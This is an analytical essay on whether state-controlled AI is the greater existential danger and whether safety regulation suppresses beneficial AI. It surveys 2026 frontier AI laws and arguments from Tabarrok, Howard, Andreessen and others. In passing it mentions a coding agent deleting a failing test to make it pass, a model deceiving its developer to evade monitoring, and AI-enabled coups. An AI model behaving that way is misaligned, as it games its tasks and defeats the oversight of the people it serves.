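# State-Controlled AI as an Existential Threat, and the Risk of Over-Regulating Private AI

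## The two claims and the rules they are about

AI safety regulation is the set of binding rules governments use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The newest of these rules apply to the handful of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some critics argue that the worst AI catastrophe would come from a government, because governments have armies, police and few external checks. In their view, rules on companies leave that danger in place while holding back useful systems.

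The argument joins two claims that need separate treatment because either could be true without the other. The state-danger claim is that state-controlled AI poses a greater existential danger than private AI. The suppression claim is that safety regulation will stop or delay systems that would have helped people.

State-controlled AI here means AI that a government owns, commands or can direct, whoever built it. Private AI is AI that companies or individuals develop and control, subject to ordinary law. The boundary between the two is shifting. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize an AI company outright, but argues that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes. This is usually called soft nationalisation. Kalash's examples include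 a 5 percent stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the United States government. A small non-voting stake would not let officials direct a model, but a veto over its release, or a contract the company cannot afford to lose, comes much closer to doing so.

The suppression claim predates all the laws below. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published the week of the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, illustrates it with an analogy that its writer admits is glib. In it, the hammer has just been invented, and worried people want every buyer to get a government licence first. The hammer's defenders would let anyone buy one, make assault a crime and pay for police. Critics at the time also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out their competitors. They objected that President Biden's executive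 order of that week set an arbitrary threshold of 10^26 computing operations used to train a model. The order required reporting above that threshold but did not cap training, and the American state laws of 2025 and 2026 use the same number in much the same way.

Suppression is also a weaker charge than over-regulation, which means regulation that sacrifices benefits greater than the harm it prevents. A rule that delays a useful product by a month suppresses something, but it is not over-regulation if the delay prevents at least as much harm as the benefit lost.

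### Four positions

Since neither claim implies the other, there are four positions to take, and each points to a different policy.

| | Regulation will suppress much beneficial AI | Regulation will suppress little |
|---|---|---|
| State-controlled AI is the greater existential danger | Tight limits on what governments may do with AI; companies answer to liability, criminal and competition law | Strict law for every holder of powerful AI, with ministries, police and armed forces inside its reach |
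| Private AI is at least as great a danger | Light rules on companies and few new limits on the state; public money for defences against AI-enabled attacks | Strict rules on companies, up to licences or government-run development of the most powerful models |

The upper right-hand cell, which is easy to overlook, covers people who fear the state most and want extensive law to restrain it. They might want courts to have power over police use of AI, outside inspection of military systems, and a ban on governments scoring citizens. They would object to a safety statute mainly for its gaps. The state-danger claim supports lighter rules for companies only with the further premise that rules on companies do nothing about the danger from governments, or make it worse.

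### What would count as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as through a tyranny that can never be removed. A disease that killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could recover.

Three other terms describe how AI might cause harm or make it last. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as a criminal gang that uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. A small example is a coding agent that deletes a failing test when asked to make it pass. Lock-in is a situation that becomes practically impossible to reverse, such as the rule of a family whose automated police detect every attempt to organise against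 it.

A state could cause an existential catastrophe by destruction. Suppose two nuclear powers let AI systems interpret missile warnings and recommend a response, because their own missiles might be destroyed during a slower human review. A false alarm on one side could then set off a real launch, and the other side's system would respond within minutes. Or a weapons programme might use AI to design a pathogen that spreads faster and kills more reliably than any natural one, and then lose control of it. To be existential, the damage in either case would have to reach nearly everyone or leave the survivors unable to rebuild, and even a very large war could fall short of that.

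Permanent tyranny, by contrast, need not kill many people. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers to fire when ordered, officials to keep the files, and informers to report their neighbours. Those people can refuse or change sides, and the ruler eventually dies. AI could weaken each of these limits. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the soldiers and officials it would otherwise have to win over. Once in power, it could use automated surveillance to find opponents before they find one another, and leave systems to enforce its orders after its members die. The result would be existential only if no outside power were able and willing to overthrow the regime, so the regime would have to rule the world or share it with regimes of the same kind.

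Neither route strictly requires a government. A company or a terrorist group might build the pathogen, and a company's leaders might attempt the coup. A misaligned AI system could do either without any human intending it. The state-danger claim therefore depends on how likely governments are to follow these routes compared with the alternatives.

### The forms of regulation, from lightest to heaviest

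**Disclosure** rules require a developer to publish what it is doing about risk. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most duties on those with yearly revenue over $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, shows that such a company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, responds to those it finds, guards unreleased models against theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must also publish a report with each new model. The company writes its own framework and is then legally required to follow it.

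**Incident reporting** rules require a developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Under the same Californian law, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Critical incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The public sees only a yearly anonymised summary of the reports.

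Illinois is the first American state to require outside **audits** of frontier models, but the requirement does not take effect until January 2028, and no other American requirement of this kind is yet in force. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars financial ties between auditor and developer, forbids payment that depends on the result, and gives the auditor unredacted documents. The auditor judges whether the company complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

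**Pre-release testing** examines the model itself. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and test them against adversarial attack. A model is presumed to fall in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer runs these tests, and no official has to approve the results before release. In the United States, government testing is voluntary. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

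**Licensing** requires developers to get official permission before building or releasing a model. None of the three American frontier laws requires this. The closest is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so the filing registers companies without any official assessment of their models. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI go further, requiring a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that can sway opinion.

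**Bans** forbid a practice altogether. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated settings. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. These provisions apply to governments as well as companies, but the Act exempts military and national-security uses. It does not forbid training a model above a given size.

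### The law at the end of 2026

Much of the AI Act has yet to apply. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. These duties were to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The delay does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

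In the United States the binding frontier rules come from three states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement on file before operating | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly |
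| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

In *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper sees these laws as an emerging national standard, because a disclosure made for one state is public everywhere. It gives 2028 as the start date only for the Illinois audits, but the statute also delays the framework duty until the same day. New York's law has its own regulator, which Pozza, Scott and White describe in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* as a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make further rules.

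All three laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. That threshold is many orders of magnitude below an existential catastrophe, so the laws would cover warning signs of the worst outcomes only if those signs first appear as smaller disasters or near misses. Their drafters also had companies in mind. New York and Illinois place the duties on a "person", a term that covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies. On a plain reading, a government agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under either law.

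Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will work out standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord, which moves the checking back to the companies, with a June 2026 presidential order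 that set up a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as void where it conflicts with federal regulation. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President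 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. No court had ruled on Colorado's Act when the state replaced it in May with a milder law built on notices to consumers.

The proposal now before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which the three state laws cover. Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

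## The argument that governments are the more dangerous holders of AI

The case against governments starts with powers that companies lack. Governments have a monopoly on force, so soldiers and police can lawfully do things that would send a company's guards to prison. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued on a show from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that those who successfully inflict violence have the final say. A government can also compel firms by demanding their records, blocking their exports or keeping their products off the market. It can classify a weapons programme and prosecute anyone who reveals it, whereas a company has to open its files when a judge orders it to. Finally, a national government has no authority above it. It answers to its own voters, legislature and courts, where those still work, and to other governments.

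Other people cite the same powers as a reason to put governments in charge of catastrophic risk. Andrew Leigh's book on the subject treats nuclear war and bioterrorism as problems for government, because governments control the military, levy taxes and provide public goods. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, objected that government often causes existential risks, and gave nuclear weapons as an example.

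To show that governments would handle AI worse than companies would, proponents must explain what governments want, not just point to their power.

### Tabarrok's argument from incentives

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, supplies one. Maxwell Tabarrok writes the blog Maximum Progress, and his essay drew long replies on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Its argument has five premises:

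1. An existential catastrophe would do nearly all its harm outside any one country and after its current leaders have left office, so governments give it little weight.
2. Governments gain from military advantage over their rivals and from tools for controlling their own people, and rules on companies do not change this.
3. When governments regulate civilian technology, they favour small, well-organised groups over everyone else.
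4. Government involvement will therefore speed up the most dangerous uses of AI relative to the beneficial ones.
5. Safety advocates cannot escape these incentives by winning good laws, because the same incentives will later bend those laws to other purposes.

Tabarrok concludes that believing AI poses an existential risk is no reason to give governments more influence over it. Premise 4 includes the word "relative" because he expects government control to slow AI as a whole, and he objects to which uses would suffer most. His precedent is nuclear technology, where governments raced to build weapons while cracking down on civilian use.

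### Which premises survive

Tabarrok argues that governments neglect distant harms, since they borrow at the expense of future taxpayers and spend billions subsidising fossil fuels despite climate change. These are fair examples, but his argument holds only if companies do better at avoiding such harms. A LessWrong commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would then entrust existential risk to firms, which care about next quarter's profit.

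Tabarrok answered that firms are better than governments at taking the future into account, because an asset's price reflects its future earnings. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, since that would lower the sale price of the farm. A politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell. But the farmer has this incentive because he owns the soil, and he has no such incentive to protect the river his fertiliser pollutes. An AI catastrophe is more like the damage to the river, because a company can lose at most everything it owns, which is a tiny fraction of what everyone else would lose.

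Some officials also care more about these risks than premise 1 implies. David Mathers, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that President Biden's commerce secretary had just appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent misalignment researcher, to a top post at the government's AI safety institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British equivalent, wrote that his colleagues were considering both misuse and misalignment, though he called the situation "contingent and precious". California's incident-reporting rules now cover some cases of a model deceiving its developer, which contradicts Tabarrok's earlier claim that no government would consider rules on misalignment.

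The premise about military advantage is much stronger. Tabarrok could already point to autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel and to American military contracts with Palantir and Anduril. People who want more regulation also accept this premise. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes governments removing safeguards for fear that China or the United States will dominate AI, and concludes that national security requires stronger rules.

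Mathers accepted that governments will militarise AI but denied that this counts against regulation. He wrote that government can do less in one area and more in another. A state can leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so leaving it alone does nothing to prevent militarisation. On LessWrong, quetzal_rainbow added that anyone who wants to keep governments from doing bad work on AI needs a law forbidding it.

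Mathers also argued that slowing commercial research would slow military AI, because companies do much of the basic science for commercial reasons. Tabarrok's own later writing supports this argument. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (Tabarrok, 2024) disputes Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that the American national-security state will take over AI research by about 2027 or 2028. Tabarrok expects governments to buy AI much as they buy electricity or steel, and to keep only the last steps of production secret, as they do with the B-2 bomber. If militaries build their weapons on commercial AI, a rule that delays a commercial model will usually delay the weapon too. The exceptions are militaries that train their own models or get access to commercial models before the rules let anyone else use them.

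Tabarrok can still argue that regulation slows civilian AI more than military AI. Suppose a licensing law delays civilian AI by two years and military AI by one. Both arrive later, but the vaccines and security software that might protect people fall a year further behind the weapons. Whether the world is then safer depends on how much protection those defences provide and how much an extra year to prepare provides. Tabarrok does not compare the two, so premise 4 does not establish that regulation raises the total risk.

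His main evidence that organised groups get their way is a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. One senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence could threaten humanity's existence, and suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. A single hearing is weak evidence, and three states have since passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk. But lobbies do shape most statutes, and there is no apparent reason to expect AI laws to be different.

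Premise 5 rests on the American environmental movement of the 1970s, which Tabarrok regards as a reasonable upper bound on what AI safety lobbying could achieve. The movement won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Tabarrok argues that NEPA now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. It has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Its paperwork also hurts Terraform Industries, a start-up trying to make fuel from sunlight and air, far more than it hurts Shell. He expects permit-based AI laws to backfire in the same way.

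A commenter called tlevin replied that one bad law proves little, and that Tabarrok would have to show that NEPA is a better guide to AI law than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting CFCs. Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that Germany's investment in solar research in the early 2000s did great good even though German energy policy as a whole turned out badly, and that its supporters could win it without backing restrictions on nuclear power. Tabarrok called this fair, but answered that even narrow campaigns spread a fear of AI that others can use to promote worse laws.

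NEPA also weakens Tabarrok's argument in one respect. As he notes, the environmental laws of that period regulate the federal government more strictly than anyone else. A popular movement persuaded a state to bind its own agencies, and someone who fears state-controlled AI should want to repeat that. The comparison with permits also fits licensing proposals better than it fits the American frontier AI laws, none of which requires a licence.

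Tabarrok's claims about military incentives and organised interests therefore hold, and his claim about distant harms applies to companies as well as governments. His warning about laws that go wrong is a reason to draft them carefully. These premises do not justify opposing every safety rule. As tlevin put it, they show that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that campaigning for a specific rule does harm. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), for example, the legal scholar Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general but still thinks there is a case for targeted rules on catastrophic harm.

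Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, went further and granted that regulation often goes wrong, but he supports it because he thinks the world is in even more danger without it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to this kind of reasoning. He argued that if the pessimists are wrong about AI, their drastic remedies could themselves cause the catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at making AI do what people intend. He was unsure how likely this was.

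### Who keeps the full models

A second argument is that safety rules would lead to dangerous concentrations of power, whatever governments want. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes this argument against a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to build them. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, a research and teaching group that favours wide access to AI.

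Howard starts from the fact that someone can always use a general-purpose model for harm, just as someone can write a blackmail note with any pen. A regulator who wants a guarantee against misuse therefore has to deny the public the model itself and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff still have the full model and can retrain it for new tasks, study its internal workings and use it to build its successor, so their lead over everyone else grows.

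Anyone who wants to compete then has a strong reason to steal the model, which is only a file of numbers, or to train one, which Howard estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million. He expects big companies, governments and organised crime to end up with full models while ordinary people have only the restricted service. He argues that such gaps in power have historically ended in violence or subjection. AI-assisted surveillance might make even violence useless against the people in control, so society might never reverse the mistake.

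Howard discusses states mainly as regulators. He thinks a licensing board that decided who could build the most powerful technology could be the most powerful group in the world. Enforcing its decisions could require surveillance of personal computers, because volunteers could link their gaming machines over the internet to train a model together. But the first holders of AI he worries about are companies, which would know more than the governments trying to restrain them and might become more powerful than any state. His argument supports a fear of concentrated power, but it implies that governments are the greater danger only if they end up controlling the companies.

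The argument applies most to laws that license development or stop developers from publishing their models. The American state laws do neither, and Howard favours disclosure and rules on high-risk uses. His claim that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, is harder to accept. Developers use new models inside their own companies before releasing them, which is why California's law covers internal use. He also expects open access to help defenders more than attackers, since most people want to protect and create. That is plausible for software, where one good patch can protect millions of machines, but much less so for pathogens, because a single attacker could release one and a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone.

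David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, made the political version of this case in a November 2025 interview, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). He argued that the main risk from AI is George Orwell's *1984*, in which a ruling party watches everyone and rewrites the past, rather than *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity. Part of his concern was political slant in what models tell people, and the episode notes, a16z crypto's *Trump's Tech Czar on Crypto, AI, and American Innovation*, list a segment called "'Woke' vs. Orwellian AI".

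His remedy is competition. Fortune (2025) reported that in August of that year Sacks had credited the rivalry between several strong AI companies with preventing an "Orwellian" outcome in which one model or faction rules the rest. Rivalry limits what any one company can do, but it gives much less protection against a government that can send all of them the same order. Someone who saw *1984* as the main danger would want limits on what officials may demand from AI companies and how they may use the results, and light regulation of the companies provides neither.

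### How a regulator could raise the risk

A government could also make catastrophe more likely without holding any AI itself, simply by regulating badly. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn described four ways this might happen in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), each in the form of a short story:

- A safety researcher worries that her company has not fully explored what a new model can do. Her manager makes her work instead on a trivial fault, poor recognition of people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, because a federal agency will not approve the model until she fixes it.
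- The agency approves large computing runs for Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, whose requests fit its forms. It turns down a group that wants to run a harmless experiment on how models work inside.
- The United States panics after a hit film and shuts down its AI companies. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years the technology is back where it was, in countries that care less about safety.
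- A licensing law outlaws the most useful open models. Everyone has to buy from the largest companies, and three of them come to make more than half of all American manufactured goods and dictate policy to the government.

1a3orn did not expect all four to come true, and designed some of them to exclude others, but claimed that more than one of these patterns will appear if heavy regulation passes. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* adds the prediction that companies will pass off a dangerous new model as a slight improvement on an old one to avoid the cost of certifying it again, and cites Boeing's 737 MAX 8 as the precedent.

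The stories show how a rule can defeat its purpose, but not how often that happens or whether having no rule would be worse. Aircraft makers also deal with outdated paperwork and rules that suit established firms, and flying is still very probably safer than it would be without regulation. The comparison is limited because engineers broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe, while AI researchers disagree about whether today's methods could produce a dangerous system at all. A law written during that disagreement could easily lock in the wrong tests. The risk is greatest with rules that specify the tests. California's law avoids doing so by leaving the framework to each company.

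Only the story about defence contractors depends on the state's own demand for AI. In it, a safety law slows independent safety research while military suppliers carry on, which is the mechanism that Tabarrok's fourth premise requires. In the story about licensing, the danger comes from companies that have grown stronger than the government.

### From misuse to existential catastrophe

A state could jail thousands of people because of a faulty prediction system, or kill a hundred thousand with drones, without causing an existential catastrophe. Seth Herd made this point in a reply to Tabarrok on LessWrong, writing that readers mainly concerned about extinction would worry less about the "most dystopian uses" of AI unless Tabarrok meant something like a tyranny lasting a billion years.

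Tabarrok had warned of permanent tyranny two years earlier, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), and his argument goes further than any of those above.

| | Most dangerous holder of AI | Worst outcome | Argues that a state would cause an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabarrok, 2024 | Governments and their militaries | Higher existential risk from arms races and careless state projects | Says governments raise the risk, but traces no full path to catastrophe |
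| Howard | Companies with full models, then whoever copies or steals them | Destruction of society, perhaps irreversible | No |
| Sacks | Whoever gains political control of the models | A society like that of *1984* | No, since he does not argue that it would be permanent |
| 1a3orn | Differs from story to story | Higher extinction risk | Only indirectly, through bad rules |
| Tabarrok, 2022 | A world government | Mass killing and permanent stagnation | Yes |

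The 2022 essay answers the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless, but a black one destroys the civilisation that draws it. Bostrom suggested that protection against some black balls might require worldwide surveillance and policing. In his most extreme illustration, everyone on Earth wears a device that streams sound and video to an AI, which alerts the police to anything suspicious.

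Tabarrok argues that such a state would be an existential risk. To stop every dangerous invention for centuries, it would have to stay in power the whole time, which would mean crushing dissent. It would also have to suppress harmless technologies that might enrich or arm a rival group, as new industries once gave merchants the means to challenge landowners. Humanity would stagnate until a natural disaster wiped it out. The state would also develop nuclear weapons, AI and perhaps engineered diseases to stay ahead of its own subjects. If a narrow faction took control of it, there would be no outside government left to resist.

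This describes lock-in, and it meets the condition that no outside power could overthrow the regime. The historical part of the argument is weaker. Tabarrok notes that several massacres by states came close to Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, which is the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. At one point he treats that threshold as a definition of existential risk, but a catastrophe of that size would fall far short of an existential one.

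The argument's larger limit is that it concerns a single world government with near-total surveillance, which does not exist and which no current AI law would create. A national government still has rivals abroad and could reach that position only by using AI to defeat or dominate them. Tabarrok does not try to show that this is likely. He also accepts that moderate international policing of nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies could do some good.

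Readers of the 2022 essay accused Tabarrok of overstating the position of Bostrom, who analysed the surveillance state without recommending it all things considered. One reader added that strong controls might be needed only for a limited period of high danger. Tabarrok replied that this works only with a reliable way to take the powers back afterwards, and that the people who hold them will use them to prevent that.

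Others who share his fear of permanent tyranny want more regulation because of it. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, supports a pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He thinks AGI makes totalitarianism more likely, and he wants more time to prevent that outcome. Kokotajlo proposes, at minimum, making developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can run a secret AGI project. If that rule covered only companies, governments could still run one.

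## The argument that safety regulation will suppress beneficial AI

Safety rules could hold back useful AI even if every official meant well and no government wanted the technology for itself. The suppression claim therefore does not depend on Tabarrok's premises about what governments want.

### Permissionless innovation

Most versions of the argument draw on an idea called permissionless innovation. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, did not coin the term but did much to popularise it, according to the Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs the Precautionary Principle*. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which the law restricts an invention until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, people may try new products and business models unless those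 who want a restriction make a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm to society. Society deals with other problems if they appear.

Under permissionless innovation, a company could launch an AI tutor without asking anyone, and parents could sue if it harmed their children. Thierer thinks that lawsuits, public pressure, education and self-regulation almost always work better than approval in advance. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) acknowledges that many policies lie between permissionless innovation and approval in advance. California's disclosure law is much closer to the permissionless end than a licence would be.

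Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could accept Thierer's default and argue that frontier models fall under the exception. But Thierer makes the exception hard to use, because elsewhere in the book he opposes preventive restrictions without clear evidence of actual, "not merely hypothetical", harm. That standard is reasonable for a taxi app, since the first few accidents would supply the evidence and lawmakers could then protect everyone else. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could act on the evidence. A rule meant to prevent one therefore has to rely on weaker evidence, such as laboratory tests, near misses and smaller accidents.

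### Four ways to lose a useful system

The simplest loss from regulation is delay. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing its $99 home genetic test. Thierer cites the order as an example of precaution. The agency began to authorise some of the company's health reports in 2015, so customers lost the use of those reports temporarily. Whether that was over-regulation depends on how many people would have made bad medical decisions in the meantime because of inaccurate results.

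Compliance can also cost too much for a small firm, even if officials answer the same day. Suppose a law requires documents, legal advice and an audit that together cost every firm $1 million a year. That is 20 percent of revenue for a start-up earning $5 million and 0.01 percent for a company earning $10 billion. The start-up may sell itself to the larger company or stay out of the market. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said that the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, left smaller firms facing endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small firms, but that would not reduce delays at large ones.

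Established firms may even want a rule because their rivals cannot afford to comply with it, which is a form of regulatory capture. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, makes this argument central to *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay on the a16z website. He borrows the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla). Thierer calls the same strategy a "regulatory moat" in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*.

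Andreessen cites as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to end the problem of banks that were too big to fail, and he points out that the same banks are now much larger. This does not show that the law caused their growth, since banks can also grow through mergers and with the economy. Altman's call for a licensing agency may have served OpenAI, and Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would gain from having no such agency, but these motives prove little in either direction. Andreessen himself accepts that identifying people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

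The last loss is the hardest to measure, because it consists of experiments that nobody tries. An investor who expects an agency to refuse a licence will not fund the company, so there is no application to count. Thierer's example is the early internet. Users could not trade on it until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that even sending commercial email over its predecessor, the ARPANET, was illegal. The people who made that rule probably could not imagine online shops or search engines, so they had no idea what they were preventing. However, the restriction was not a safety rule, and it applied to a network that the government had built for its own purposes. The example shows that a ban can cause large hidden losses, but it is little evidence of how often safety rules do.

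Thierer also argues that technologies become safe through experiments. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all risky at first and improved through repeated failures. This argument supports letting people test most AI products on a small scale. It is much weaker for a system whose first serious failure could spread worldwide, because trial and error depends on people surviving the failure and correcting it.

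### The asymmetry of blame

Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, a reply to Altman's Senate testimony, argues that even a conscientious regulator has a reason to block too much. Officials will face public anger if they license an AI product that then causes trouble, but very little if they reject one that would have done great good, because hardly anyone notices when a company never comes into existence.

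An example with invented numbers shows the harm this can do. Suppose an agency reviews 100 medical AI products a year. Ninety are useful and would each save 20 lives, while ten are harmful and would each kill 50 people before the agency withdrew them. No test separates the two groups perfectly, so the agency has to choose between a lenient test and a strict one.

| Invented figures | Lenient test | Strict test |
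|---|---|---|
| Useful products approved | 80 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| Harmful products approved | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lives saved | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Deaths caused | 200 | 50 |
| Net lives saved | 1,400 | 950 |

The lenient test saves 450 more lives on balance, but journalists can trace 200 deaths to products the agency approved under it, compared with 50 under the strict test. The strict test keeps useful products from 600 people who die as a result, but they will appear to have died of ordinary illnesses. Their families will have no reason to blame the agency, so an official who wants to keep the job will choose the strict test.

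If each harmful product killed 300 people instead of 50, the strict test would do better, saving a net 700 lives compared with 400 under the lenient test. The two tests would save the same number at 200 deaths per harmful product. The asymmetry of blame shows which way officials are likely to lean, but whether they lean too far depends on how much damage the worst approved product could do.

Public pressure can sometimes correct the bias. Reason's article credits the Right to Try movement with successfully challenging, at the state level, the rule that dying cancer patients must wait for the FDA's permission to try new drugs. Those patients know which treatment they want, whereas people who would benefit from an AI system that nobody has built cannot campaign for it because they do not know they would benefit.

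Companies are biased toward releasing AI systems, because they earn money from a release and bear only part of the harm it causes. Regulators' fear of blame, which biases them against release, matters most under a licensing law, but it could also lead a regulator with lighter powers, such as New York's new office, to write stricter rules later.

### The benefits the critics expect

The harm from suppressing AI depends on how beneficial the suppressed systems would have been, and Andreessen expects more from them than anyone else discussed here. He predicts new medicines, progress on climate change, an endlessly patient tutor for every child, and perhaps the most dramatic economic boom in history. He starts from research showing that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and work, live longer and make better decisions, and he expects AI to improve all of these outcomes by extending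 everyone's intelligence. But the research compares people with one another and does not measure what happens when a whole population gets a new tool. Some of the advantages it finds, such as winning a better job, cannot go to everyone at once.

His economic argument is that AI lets each worker produce more, so prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the workers who lost their old jobs. He says every major technology so far has followed this pattern. He also calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that software is not alive and has no goals. He therefore has little reason to count preventing misalignment as a benefit of regulation. A reader who takes misalignment seriously could accept all his economics and still want safety rules.

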